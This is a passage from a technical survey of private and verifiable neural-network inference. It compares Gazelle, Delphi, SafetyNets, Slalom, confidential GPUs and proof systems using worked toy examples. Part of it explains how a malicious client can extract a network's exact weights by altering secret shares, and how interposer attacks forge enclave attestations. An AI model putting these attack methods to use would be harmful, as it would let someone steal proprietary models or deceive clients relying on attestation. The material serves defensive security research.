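| Offline time | 55 µs | 9.5 s | 9.34 s |
| Online time | 13.6 µs | 2.4 s | 3.56 s |

The offline phase therefore consists entirely of making and sending garbled circuits. The linear layers account for the remaining 1.2 seconds of online time. They involve about 61 million multiplications, which would take 1.1 seconds at the 19 nanoseconds per multiplication measured for a large convolution.

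This calculation also supports the final paper's ReLU time over the draft's much longer one. At the draft's rate, the ReLUs in the CIFAR-10 network would take 22.6 seconds, but the draft reports 3.56 seconds for the whole online phase.

Max pooling needs even more data, about 24 kilobytes per output. The largest digit network has 10,340 ReLUs and 2,560 pooling outputs, which should add up to 96 megabytes of offline traffic, but Juvekar and colleagues measured 47.5 megabytes. They probably took the maximum before applying ReLU, which gives the same result with only about a quarter as many ReLUs.

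Designers can avoid much of this time and traffic if they accept slightly lower accuracy. In the versions that Liu and colleagues trained, the CryptoNets network classified 98.95% of digits correctly, and the network with ReLU and max pooling classified 99.31%. In Gazelle, the more accurate network takes 27 times as long as the CryptoNets network and needs 140 times as much traffic. Making the more accurate network narrower, with a quarter of the ReLUs, cut its online traffic in MiniONN from 637 to 159 megabytes and lowered its accuracy to 98.42%.

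### Outside the data centre

Gazelle's two test machines were in the same data centre, where sending a gigabyte takes little time. Over a connection of 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, the 1,236 megabytes for one CIFAR-10 photograph would take 99 seconds to transfer, including 24 seconds in the online phase. Waiting for replies would add only 1.4 seconds with a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, since each of the seven ReLU layers needs two rounds.

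On such a connection, Gazelle is slow because of its traffic, and faster encrypted arithmetic would hardly help. The digit networks that use squaring would still be almost instant, since their 0.5 megabytes take 0.04 seconds to transfer. MiniONN would need more than 12 minutes to transfer the data for one photograph.

CIFAR-10 photographs have only 32 × 32 pixels, far fewer than a retinal image has. ResNet-50, a standard classifier for larger photographs, computes 9.6 million ReLUs per image. With Gazelle's circuits, these would require about 68 gigabytes of traffic, which would take about an hour and a half to send at 100 megabits per second.

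Garimella and colleagues used ResNet-50 to show that timing only the linear layers can be misleading. The designers of a hardware accelerator for Gazelle's encrypted layers had reported 198 milliseconds for this network. Adding the online work for the ReLUs brought the total to 215 seconds, even over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

### Offline work for every image

A garbled circuit is safe for only one input, so the server has to garble new circuits for each image. Garimella, Jha and colleagues (2021) stress this requirement in *CryptoNite*, their study of complete systems.

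The offline phase must be repeated for every photograph, whereas the converted weights and the client's rotation keys can be reused. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, it accounts for 72% of Gazelle's time and 76% of its traffic. Doing this work in advance shortens the client's wait only if there is enough idle time between requests, and she has to store 940 megabytes of circuits for each photograph she prepares for.

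*CryptoNite* examines what happens when the storage runs out. It uses Delphi, a successor to Gazelle that also moves the homomorphic encryption offline, much as MiniONN does. With ResNet-32, a classifier for images of the same small size, the online phase took 9.4 seconds, but each image required 5.3 gigabytes of prepared material. A phone with 8 gigabytes free could store the material for only one image. Any further request would have to wait for the offline work, which can make the answer take 10 to 1,000 times as long.

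Garimella and colleagues later measured the client's storage at 18.2 kilobytes per ReLU, more than three times the size of Gazelle's circuits, probably because Delphi works with longer numbers. At that rate, ResNet-18 needs 41 gigabytes for one 64 × 64 image. *Towards Fast and Scalable Private Inference* (Mo, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) reports 498 gigabytes for the same network on the larger images of ImageNet.

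Garimella and colleagues also simulated a day of requests to see when the preparation falls behind. They gave the client 128 gigabytes of storage, enough to hold the prepared data for three images. The average wait began to rise at one request every two hours, and requests started to queue at one every 70 minutes.

Of the 1,809 seconds of offline work for one image, homomorphic encryption took 1,080, data transfer 704 and garbling 25. Gazelle would have to do the encrypted computation online, because its server computes on the encrypted real input. Delphi's online time therefore looks much better than Gazelle's would, but the client and server still have to do the offline work for every image, so total time is the fairer comparison for a busy service.

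Swapping the two roles, so that the client garbles the circuits and the server evaluates them, cuts the client's storage for ResNet-18 from 41 gigabytes to 8, because the server now stores the circuits. The online phase is also about twice as fast, because the server evaluates the circuits much faster than the client's device can. But the client's device uses about 1.8 times as much energy on the circuits. The circuits still have to cross the network, and 83.5% of the traffic is now upload, which is the slower direction on most home connections.

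## What each scheme reveals about the model

A SafetyNets client needs a complete copy of the network. A Gazelle client is supposed to learn only the network's output, the number of layers and the size of each layer, but this holds only if she follows the protocol. A client who alters the numbers she sends back can recover every weight, using far fewer queries than an attacker who works only with the outputs.

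### Why a SafetyNets client needs the weights

At the end of each matrix product, the client compares the polynomial from the last round with W̃(q, s) · Ỹ(s, r). She can trace the activation value, Ỹ(s, r), back to the input, but she has to compute the weight value, W̃(q, s), from her own copy of the weights.

In the example modulo 97, the client caught the cheating server because its false polynomial gave 60 instead of 45. If she had asked the server for the weight value, it could have answered 5 instead of 28. Multiplying 5 by the activation value of 12 gives 60, so she would have accepted the false result.

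The server could instead commit to the weights in advance, but its proof messages would still leak them. In the same example, the honest round polynomial was (21 + x)(5 + x). The client knows the second factor from her input, so she can divide by it and learn two linear equations in the four weights, W̃(10, 0) = 21 and W̃(10, 1) = 22. A second proof with a different random row point would give her two more, enough to solve for the whole matrix. Keeping the weights secret therefore requires a zero-knowledge proof as well as a commitment.

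SafetyNets also hides nothing from the server, which receives the inputs unencrypted and computes the outputs. Ghodsi and colleagues state that the protocol provides no privacy and leave combining integrity with privacy to future work. SafetyNets suits a client who owns the network, or uses an open one, and rents only the hardware. A hospital that wants to sell diagnoses without revealing its network can't use it.

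### What a Gazelle client can see

Gazelle hides from the client all the weights and biases, the filter sizes, the stride (how many pixels a filter moves at each step) and which layers are convolutional. Juvekar and colleagues argue that a network's owner is likely to consider these parts proprietary. The client does learn the number of layers and the number of values in each.

Gazelle's client learns about the model's architecture because she takes part in every non-linear layer. Each one involves an exchange of messages, so she can count the layers. She could only estimate a layer's size from the ciphertexts alone, since each has 2,048 slots whether or not the server uses them all. But she also evaluates one garbled circuit for each ReLU, so she can count the ReLUs exactly. She presumably learns the type of activation function too, because she needs the layout of the gates to evaluate a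 circuit.

The server computes the linear layers by itself. A convolution and a fully connected layer produce the same kind of ciphertext, so the client can't tell from the ciphertext which one the server used. The rotation keys that the server requests could reveal the difference, however. If it requested keys only for the rotation distances that a 3 × 3 filter requires, the client could infer the filter's size. The server can avoid this by requesting a standard set of keys that covers many possible networks, but the client then has to upload more data.

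A client can also make good guesses from the layer sizes. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network turns 3,072 numbers into 65,536. A fully connected layer of this size would need 201 million weights, so it is almost certainly a convolution with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values. The first layer of the CryptoNets network turns 784 pixels into 845 values. Since 845 is 5 × 13 × 13, the layer probably has five channels and a stride of two.

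The server can hide the sizes by adding dummy values and dummy layers. Juvekar and colleagues say this adds a "proportional computational expense" but give no figures. Making all seven ReLU layers of the CIFAR-10 network look as large as the first would increase the number of ReLUs from 173,056 to 458,752. Based on the single-ReLU benchmarks, the circuits' traffic would grow from 1.2 to 3.3 gigabytes and their running time from 12 to 31 seconds. Disguising the network as one with ten such layers would take 4.7 gigabytes of traffic. Rounding each layer up to the next power of two would add less overhead, at most doubling the number of ReLUs, but would still give the client a rough idea of the size.

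MiniONN also reveals the filter size, probably because the client helps prepare the linear layers and must know which of her random numbers belong to which weighted sum. For a 3 × 3 filter, each sum covers nine values per channel.

Gazelle also reveals the size of the client's image to the server. This matters little if the network expects a fixed size, because the client can resize the image before encrypting it.

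### Partial sums and noise

A ciphertext can contain by-products of the server's computation that reveal weights. In the earlier example of the hybrid method, with the input (1, 0, 2, 1), the server rotated the partial sums (1, 14, 10, 13) by two places and added to get the results 11 and 27. If the ciphertext had six slots and the last two were empty, the same step would produce (11, 27, 10, 13, 1, 14), and the client would receive four partial sums along with the two results. The 1 in the fifth slot is 1 · 1 + 2 · 0. The client knows that her second input was zero, so she could read off the first weight.

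If the values fill all the slots and their number is a power of two, every slot ends up with a complete sum, so this problem doesn't arise. Otherwise, the server has to add a random number to each leftover slot. In hidden layers, the masks for the ReLU step already do this if the server masks all 2,048 slots. In the last layer, the client receives unmasked scores, so the server has to mask the leftover slots separately. Convolutions on images padded with zeros have the same problem at the edges, which packed convolution avoids.

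The noise is a more serious leak. A ciphertext has 2,048 noise values, one for each coefficient, and the client knows the noise she started with. Without protection, she could get thousands of equations about the weights from a single image, even if she follows the protocol.

One standard remedy is noise flooding, in which the server adds enough random noise to hide the original noise. Gazelle's parameters don't allow this. The noise is about 30 bits long after a linear layer, and a common rule is to add noise 2^40 times as large. That would bring it to about 70 bits, but decryption fails above 39 bits. Flooding would therefore require a ciphertext modulus of about 91 bits instead of 60, which in turn requires at least 4,096 slots.

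Gazelle finishes the decryption inside a garbled circuit, where the client can't see the noise, but its published measurements almost certainly leave this step out. The step requires the client to enter a 60-bit number for each value instead of a 20-bit share. At 48 bytes per oblivious transfer, that input alone would take 2.9 kilobytes, but the measured online traffic for a whole ReLU is 1.68 kilobytes. The total traffic for the CIFAR-10 network is also too small to include the extra data. An earlier draft of the paper, which required the encryption to hide the server's function but gave no method for doing so, reports the same two traffic figures.

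With the protection, online traffic would be at least 4.2 kilobytes per ReLU, or about 720 megabytes for one CIFAR-10 image instead of 296. Offline traffic would also grow. The protocol as written may well hide the weights from a semi-honest client, but the benchmarks seem to come from a version that doesn't.

### Copying a network through its answers

Even a perfect protocol has to give the client her result, and results reveal something about the network. An attacker can send many inputs, collect the answers and train her own network to imitate them. Juvekar and colleagues consider this no worse than ordinary supervised learning, since she could also pay an expert to label the same images. They suggest limiting the number of queries, for example when a customer tries the network before buying it.

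An attacker can train an imitation of the network, but some attacks solve for its weights instead. A client who receives numerical scores can do this by treating the network as a formula with unknown weights. The resulting network gives the same answers, although its weights may differ from the originals. For example, doubling all the weights going into a ReLU and halving those coming out doesn't change the output.

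In *SEEK*, Chen and Fan (2022) report that the best attack of this kind needs about 200 queries per parameter for networks of up to four layers. A network with 100,000 parameters would take 20 million queries. At 0.2 seconds and 8 megabytes per query, as in Gazelle's smallest ReLU network, the attack would take 46 days and 160 terabytes of traffic. The time and traffic that Gazelle requires for each query therefore protect the network to some extent.

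A limit on queries is harder to enforce if clients can open new accounts. Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out that clients can easily remain anonymous. The server also can't look for suspicious inputs, because it can't see them.

An attacker can also use a network's outputs to work out whether a particular record was in its training set. This is called a membership inference attack, and it could reveal that somebody was the hospital's patient. Security Boulevard's *SIGuard* (2026) describes a defence that adds noise to the encrypted predictions before the client receives them, without lowering accuracy. The defence made the attack roughly as accurate as random guessing. With ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, it took 1.1 seconds, compared with 3.29 seconds for the inference itself.

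### A client who alters her shares

ReLU discards information, which makes it hard to solve for the weights, but a Gazelle client can cancel its effect. In the earlier example modulo 97, the hidden value was −5, the server's masks were 30 and 50, and the client's share was 25. The table shows what happens if the client adds 40 to her share before the ReLU and subtracts it afterwards.

| Step | Honest client | Malicious client |
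|---|---|---|
| Share she enters into the circuit | 25 | 65 |
| The circuit subtracts 30 | 92, or −5 | 35 |
| The circuit applies ReLU | 0 | 35 |
| The circuit adds 50 and she learns the sum | 50 | 85 |
| Share she encrypts for the next layer | 50 | 45 |
| The server subtracts 50 | 0 | 92, or −5 |

The −5 has passed through the ReLU unchanged. The server can't detect this because her shares look random to it whether or not she has altered them. If she does the same for every ReLU, the network becomes a linear system.

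She can also force every ReLU in a layer to output zero by adding a large negative number to her shares, and then add any values she likes. This lets her choose the input to any layer. Suppose the last layer has the matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4]]. If she feeds it (1, 0), the scores are (1, 3), which is the first column of weights. One query therefore reveals as many weights as there are classes. Once she knows the last layer, she can work backwards through the others.

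The attack by Lehmkuhl and colleagues recovers a model's exact weights with a 22- to 312-fold saving in queries. The number of queries depends on the number of parameters rather than the number of layers. They list Gazelle, MiniONN, SecureML and Delphi among the vulnerable protocols.

Returning only the class label instead of the scores slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Chen and Fan start from a "critical point", a set of inputs and shifts for which two classes are exactly tied, so the slightest change in the scores determines the label. To measure a hidden value of −5, the client adds a growing shift before the ReLU. The output stays at zero until the shift exceeds 5, then becomes positive and breaks the tie, which reveals the value. For a positive value, the client subtracts the shift before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards, so the two cancel until the shift exceeds the value. After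 measuring enough values on both sides of a linear layer, the client can solve for the layer's weights.

On ResNet-18, this took an average of fewer than 50 queries per parameter, with an average error below 0.03%. The network has about 11 million parameters, so extracting all of them could still take half a billion queries. The table gives the approximate rates that Chen and Fan list for different kinds of attack.

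| Attack | What the client receives | What she recovers | Deepest network | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training an imitation | Labels | Similar answers | No limit | Far below 1 |
| Solving for the weights from outputs | Scores | An equivalent network | 4 layers | About 200 |
| Altered shares (Lehmkuhl and colleagues) | Scores | The exact weights | 10 layers | 1 divided by the number of classes |
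| Altered shares (Chen and Fan) | Labels | The exact weights | No limit | About 50 |

For the network with 100,000 parameters and ten classes, altering the shares would cut the attack from 20 million queries to 10,000, and from 46 days to about half an hour. This estimated saving is larger than the one Lehmkuhl and colleagues measured, so the real attack may take several hours.

It is less clear how much the layer sizes that Gazelle reveals help an attacker. Chen and Fan's comparison doesn't vary what the attacker knows about the architecture, so it can't isolate this effect. An attacker who trains an imitation may gain little from the sizes, since she can choose a different architecture. But if she solves for the weights, she has to know how many there are, and the sizes save her from guessing. Hiding the filter size offers little protection against a client who alters her shares. She can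 set a layer's input to zero except for a single 1 and see which outputs change. With a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of one, at most nine values in each output channel will change.

### The price of stopping her

Muse, Lehmkuhl and colleagues' defence, extends the semi-honest protocol from *Delphi* (Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues, 2020). It protects the client's shares with a tag that she can't forge. A simple tag uses two numbers that only the server knows, say 7 and 20. For the share 25, the tag is 7 · 25 + 20 = 195, or 1 modulo 97. To enter 65 instead, the client needs the tag 87, which she can't compute without knowing the 7. Her chance of guessing it is 1 in 97, and far smaller in a larger field.

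The server must also ensure that the client enters the tagged share into the garbled circuit. Ordinary oblivious transfer can't check this, because it gives the client the labels for whatever bits she requests. Muse replaces it with a protocol for *conditional disclosure of secrets*, which gives her the labels only if her share matches its tag.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues tested Muse on MiniONN's CIFAR-10 network, which Gazelle also used. The offline and online phases each took about 2.2 times as long as in Delphi, and the offline phase needed about 20 times as much communication. At 18.2 kilobytes per ReLU, Delphi needs about 3 gigabytes for this network, so classifying one small photograph with Muse would require transferring about 60 gigabytes.

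Muse's offline phase was still about 21 times as fast as that of Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that is secure against malicious parties, and its online phase was 8.6 times as fast. The published code is a prototype, and Lehmkuhl and colleagues warn that some components needed for full security are incomplete, but say this doesn't affect the benchmarks.

SIMC, a later system by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, protects against the same attack with 23 to 29 times less communication than Muse and runs up to 11.4 times as fast. If the saving applies to the offline phase, traffic would fall back to about Delphi's level. A semi-honest protocol would then have little advantage for a service open to anyone.

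Muse and SIMC protect only the server. They assume the server is semi-honest, so the client still has no proof that her result is correct. They also don't prevent her from learning about the network through ordinary queries.

### Who learns what

The table shows what each party knows after one run. The entries for Gazelle assume that both parties follow the protocol and that the server hides the partial sums and the noise.

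| | SafetyNets client | SafetyNets server | Gazelle client | Gazelle server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Layer sizes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the server pads them | Yes |
| Filter and stride sizes | Yes | Yes | No, but she can sometimes guess them | Yes |
| Client's input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only its size |
| Output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

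## Slalom's comparison with trusted hardware

A client who trusts the server's processor can get both integrity and privacy. She connects to a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on the server. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a statement identifying the program it runs. The client checks this signed statement, called a *remote attestation*, with the chip maker's public key and sends her image over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. If the hardware works as intended, the machine's owner can't see the image or secretly change the program.

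Tramèr and Boneh compared SafetyNets and Gazelle with trusted hardware by running networks from both papers in an Intel SGX enclave on a desktop processor. They then built Slalom, which speeds up the enclave with an untrusted graphics processor (GPU).

### SafetyNets and Gazelle against an enclave

| | Cryptographic protocol | Enclave | Quotient | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets' speech network | About 13 inputs per second | Over 3,500 per second | 1/269 | At most 1/200 |
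| Gazelle's CIFAR-10 network | One image in 3.5 seconds, with 300 MB of traffic | 450 per second | 1/1,575 | At most 1/1,000 |

The published ratios are these quotients, rounded in the protocols' favour. The Gazelle figures cover only the online phase. Gazelle takes 12.9 seconds per image in total, which makes the enclave about 5,800 times as fast. The enclave's client also sends only the image, about 3 kilobytes.

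The systems ran on different hardware, but the differences don't come close to explaining a factor of 200 or 1,000. SafetyNets ran on a 2.1 GHz notebook processor and the enclave on a 3.4 GHz desktop processor, which explains a factor of 1.6. Gazelle ran on Amazon servers, and the enclave used a single thread.

### How a 5% overhead fits with a factor of 200

The 5% overhead that Ghodsi and colleagues measured is consistent with a 200-fold slowdown because its baseline is the same network in field arithmetic, not in an enclave. Without the proof, the notebook would process about 13.7 inputs per second instead of 13, so nearly all of the slowdown is present before the proof is added.

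The difference in speed comes from the size of the numbers. The speech network takes about 12 million multiplications per input, so at 13 inputs per second the notebook spends about 13 clock cycles on each multiplication. The enclave, at 3,500 inputs per second, completes about 12 multiplications per cycle. Numbers modulo 2^127 − 1 each fill two machine words, and multiplying two of them takes several instructions, whereas a single instruction can multiply eight pairs of ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers.

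The client's saving has the same weakness. At best, she checks proofs for about 1,100 inputs per second, 82 times as fast as she could run the network in field arithmetic. The enclave runs the network at 3,500 inputs per second, which would be about 2,200 at the notebook's clock speed. A client who accepts floating-point results could therefore probably run the network in half the time it takes to check the proof. The break-even point of about 25 recordings holds only if she would otherwise run the network in field arithmetic.

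### How Slalom divides the work

In 2018, enclaves were faster than cryptography but slower than GPUs. On MobileNet, a small image classifier, an SGX enclave processed 16 images per second and a GPU processed 900. SGX also had only 128 megabytes of protected memory. Slalom therefore runs the linear layers on the GPU and keeps the non-linear ones, which take little time, in the enclave.

The enclave has to check what the GPU returns. Freivalds' check tests a claimed matrix product C = AB by picking a random vector s and comparing Cs with A(Bs). This takes 3n² multiplications for n × n matrices, compared with n³ for computing the product the usual way. If C is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most 1/|S|, where S is the set from which the enclave draws each entry of s.

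Slalom shortens the check further by doing part of it in advance, since the weights never change. Take the matrix W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] from the earlier examples and the secret vector s = (2, 3). The enclave multiplies s by W once, which gives (11, 16), and stores the result. When the input (5, 6) arrives, the GPU returns (17, 39). The enclave computes

11 · 5 + 16 · 6 = 151 from the input, and

2 · 17 + 3 · 39 = 151 from the output,

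and accepts. The false result (17, 40) would give 154. For a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs, this check takes 4,000 multiplications instead of 4 million, even for a single input.

The vector s must stay secret. If the GPU's owner knew s, they could return (20, 37), which also gives 151. An enclave can keep such a vector secret and reuse it for later layers and inputs, while a SafetyNets client must send her challenges to the server. Slalom checks each layer twice, using vectors with random entries between −2^19 and 2^19. For a network with 50 layers, the chance of accepting a wrong result is below 1 in 22 billion.

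To hide the input from the GPU, the enclave adds a random mask. Suppose the mask is (3, 10). In the offline phase, the enclave computes W · (3, 10) = (23, 49). Online, it sends the GPU (5, 6) + (3, 10) = (8, 16), receives (40, 88) and subtracts (23, 49) to get (17, 39). Each mask can be used for only one input. MiniONN prepares its linear layers in much the same way but needs homomorphic encryption because its client, unlike Slalom's enclave, doesn't know the weights.

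After the check, the enclave applies ReLU or max pooling, divides out the scale factor and sends the next layer's input to the GPU. Rescaling after every layer keeps the numbers small enough for arithmetic modulo a 24-bit prime, and the network still uses its ordinary activation functions. Rounding lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on the networks that Tramèr and Boneh tested.

### Speedups and traffic

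The table gives Slalom's speed relative to running the whole network in the enclave.

| Network | Integrity only | Integrity and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 times | 10.7 times |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 times | 4.4 to 9.0 times |
| MobileNet with some activations removed | 6.4 times | 4.1 times |
| Standard MobileNet | 3.6 times | not given |

Slalom's headline speedups are 6 to 20 times for integrity alone and 4 to 11 times with privacy added. These figures exclude the standard MobileNet, which does so little computation per layer that checking a result instead of computing it saves less. VGG16 gains the most, partly because its weights take up about 550 megabytes, far more than SGX's protected memory. With the precomputed vectors, the enclave needs only 36 megabytes.

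The speedups with privacy also cover only the online phase. To prepare a mask, the enclave must run every linear layer on it, which is about as much work as running the network on a real input. Slalom therefore shortens the wait when requests come in bursts, but it doesn't reduce the enclave's total work. With integrity alone, the enclave doesn't need this preparation for each input, so its total work does fall.

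Slalom's simple check requires the GPU to return the result of every layer, so the enclave and the GPU exchange more than 50 megabytes for one VGG16 image. Inside one machine, at 10 gigabytes per second, that takes about 5 milliseconds. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, it would take at least 4 seconds, and a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds would add 1.6 seconds across the 16 layers. SafetyNets' sum-check proofs are far smaller, but Tramèr and Boneh rejected them because they make the prover do too much extra work. They cite an estimate by Wahby and colleagues that, with general-purpose proofs, outsourcing from a trusted chip is worthwhile only if that chip is more than two decades behind the untrusted one.

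### GPUs with their own protection

Slalom's assumption that enclaves would stay at least ten times slower than the best untrusted hardware no longer holds, because NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode. In this mode, the GPU joins a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and the hardware encrypts the data that passes between them. The main processor uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine, whereas SGX protects one program.

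*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4 to 8% loss in throughput for the language model Llama2-7B on an H100 GPU. On Intel processors without a GPU, the loss was about 5 to 6% with SGX and 5 to 11% with TDX. On machines with two processors, the overhead of SGX rose to as much as 230%. Intel supplied hardware for the study.

Other measurements are less favourable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) gives throughput gaps of 17.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 21.1% for one with 30 billion, as percentages of throughput in confidential mode. As percentages of normal throughput, which is how most people would read "overhead", the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. Requests took 21 to 27% longer in confidential mode.

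In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) traced the slowdown to an encrypted control channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to every GPU command. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a 4.5-millisecond step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. With well-configured software, the loss of speed on the newer B200 was 1 to 3%, while standard software lost 30 to 40%. Both researchers work for the company Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

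Even the worst of these figures is far smaller than the overhead of homomorphic encryption, which Chrapek and colleagues put at up to 10,000-fold. Slalom has little left to speed up when a confidential GPU is available, although its method still works with older GPUs that have no confidential mode. Chrapek and colleagues say that systems like Slalom offer weaker security because they protect only part of the computation. The random check is a minor concern, with a 1 in 22 billion chance of error. A more serious limitation is that Slalom exposes the weights to the untrusted GPU, so a hospital could use it only on a machine whose owner is allowed to see the network.

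It is unclear how well the GPU's own memory is protected. Chrapek and colleagues write that the H100 leaves it unencrypted and that the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. *CloakLM* (2026) states that both generations control access to it but store the weights unencrypted. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package to probe the memory.

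### Attacks on enclaves

Ghodsi and colleagues objected to trusted hardware in 2017 because the client has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody can tamper with the chip. Researchers have since shown that tampering with such chips is inexpensive.

Their attacks use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built one for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. When the processor signs an attestation, it fills a table with values and then looks some of them up. A secret random number, used only for that signature, determines which ones. Chuang and colleagues recovered this number by matching the ciphertexts, then combined it with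 the signature to calculate the attestation key of a fully updated Intel machine. With this key they could sign attestations for programs running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting one from a different computer.

The SGX processors of Slalom's time resisted this attack because, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), their encryption changed with every write. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. That change made enclaves practical for large language models, which need the memory, but also made them easier to attack. Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the encryption in current processors.

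An attacker can interfere with writes to memory as well as read it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a $159 device that makes memory ignore selected writes. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, and does not detect the missing write. On Intel TDX, an attacker can use this to start a virtual machine with any program and overwrite the record of what it loaded. The processor then signs a valid attestation for the wrong program. A provider could use this attack to serve a smaller network or copy the patient's image, and her check would still succeed.

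Both attacks require physical access to the machine and control of its software. Intel (2025) considers such attacks out of scope, and *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres make them harder. Guarding helps against outsiders, but the cloud provider controls the guards, and the enclave was supposed to protect the client from the provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to get access.

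Some attacks need no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL* describes another that extracts data from AMD's confidential virtual machines through the processor's cache. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can also relay a client's attested connection to a compromised machine, so the client checks a genuine enclave but encrypts her data for a different one. Meta's Private Processing, which handles WhatsApp messages, was among the affected systems.

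In 2018, Tramèr and Boneh thought that Intel would probably make SGX secure enough eventually, or that another enclave design could replace it. Eight years later, enclaves are fast enough to run the largest models, but their security still depends on who has access to the machine.

### What the client has to trust

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a client that relies on an enclave has to trust that the chip has no backdoors and that AMD's root keys are safe, and also has to trust the security processor's firmware and the service that distributes certificates. If the enclave uses a confidential GPU, the client has to trust NVIDIA's hardware and keys as well. Attestation shows only which program the enclave loaded, so somebody still has to inspect that program for mistakes. SafetyNets and Gazelle need no trusted chip on the server, but SafetyNets doesn't keep the client's input private and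 Gazelle doesn't check the server's computation, whereas an enclave would protect both.

| Approach | For a correct result | For the secrecy of her input |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | Her own device, her copy of the weights and unpredictable challenges | The server, which sees everything |
| Gazelle | The server, which must run the agreed network | The encryption and a server that follows the protocol |
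| Enclave or confidential GPU | The chip makers, the attested program and everyone with physical access | The same |
| Slalom | The same for the enclave, but not the GPU, apart from a tiny chance of error | The same for the enclave, plus the pseudorandom masks |

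## Proofs of inference that keep the weights secret

A client who doesn't trust the data centre's guards can ask for a mathematical proof instead. SafetyNets provides one only if she knows the weights, the network uses squaring instead of ReLU, and she stays online to send random challenges. Later systems keep the sum-check core but remove these conditions with polynomial commitments, lookup arguments and the Fiat–Shamir transformation. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves replies from a model with 400 billion parameters without revealing its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model.

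### Committing to a table of weights

A SafetyNets client uses her own copy of the weights to compute values of the weight table's extension, such as W̃(10, 7) = 28 in the earlier example. With a polynomial commitment, the server can instead publish a digest of the table before any request arrives, and later prove to her that the extension of that table equals 28 at (10, 7).

Sable builds its commitment from hashes. In a toy version modulo 97, the server turns the matrix [[1, 2], [3, 4]] into the polynomial f(X) = 1 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ and evaluates it at eight points, twice the number of weights. It hashes the eight values in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left. This hash, the root of a *Merkle tree*, is the commitment. The server can later reveal any of the eight values, together with a few hashes that link it to the root, but it can't change a value without changing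 the root.

To prove the value at (10, 7), the server halves the table twice. It separates the coefficients in even and odd positions, (1, 3) and (2, 4), and mixes them using the number 7:

(1 − 7) · (1, 3) + 7 · (2, 4) = (8, 10).

It then mixes 8 and 10 in the same way using the number 10, which gives (1 − 10) · 8 + 10 · 10 = 28.

The client can check the first step without seeing the table. She asks for f at the opposite points 1 and −1 and gets 10 and −2. Half their sum, 4, is the total of the even coefficients, and half their difference, 6, is the total of the odd ones. Mixing them gives (1 − 7) · 4 + 7 · 6 = 18, which matches the value of the shorter polynomial 8 + 10X at 1. If the server had halved a different table, the two values would differ at many of the points she might ask for.

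In the full scheme, the mixing numbers must be random, and the server must not know them when it commits. A further sum-check therefore moves the claim from the point in the proof to a new random point. Sable's client makes her comparisons at 153 random positions.

The server does most of the added work, because it has to encode and hash every number it commits to. In Sable these include the weights and the network's intermediate values, about 117 billion numbers for a text of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). The proof also grows, because every check opens a position in every committed table. The opened values take up 76 of the 134.8 mebibytes in a Sable proof. The commitment that Liang and colleagues use has much smaller proofs but requires a trusted setup.

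### Hiding the values that the client sees

A commitment prevents the server from changing the weights, but it doesn't necessarily keep them secret. In the toy example, the client learns from f(1) = 10 that the four weights sum to 10, and every other value she sees gives her another equation. *Sable* estimates how quickly these equations accumulate. Any half of the encoded values is enough to reconstruct the weights, and each proof opens 153 random groups of four values per column. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could recover every weight by solving linear equations, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

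To hide the weights, the server can mix random numbers into the table before encoding it. The opened values then reveal nothing as long as there are fewer opened values than random numbers. This is presumably why FlashProve's commitment lasts for only 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, the provider has to commit again after 16.5 million requests. One commitment takes about 39 minutes, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), so the limit adds little time per request.

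The sum-check messages need protection too. In the earlier example, the round polynomial was h(x) = 105 + 26x + x², from which the client could work out two equations in the weights. A standard remedy is to add a random polynomial. Suppose the server commits to m(x) = 40 + 3x + 50x² and states that m(0) + m(1) = 36 modulo 97. The client picks a random multiplier, say 2, and the server sends

h(x) + 2m(x) = 88 + 32x + 4x².

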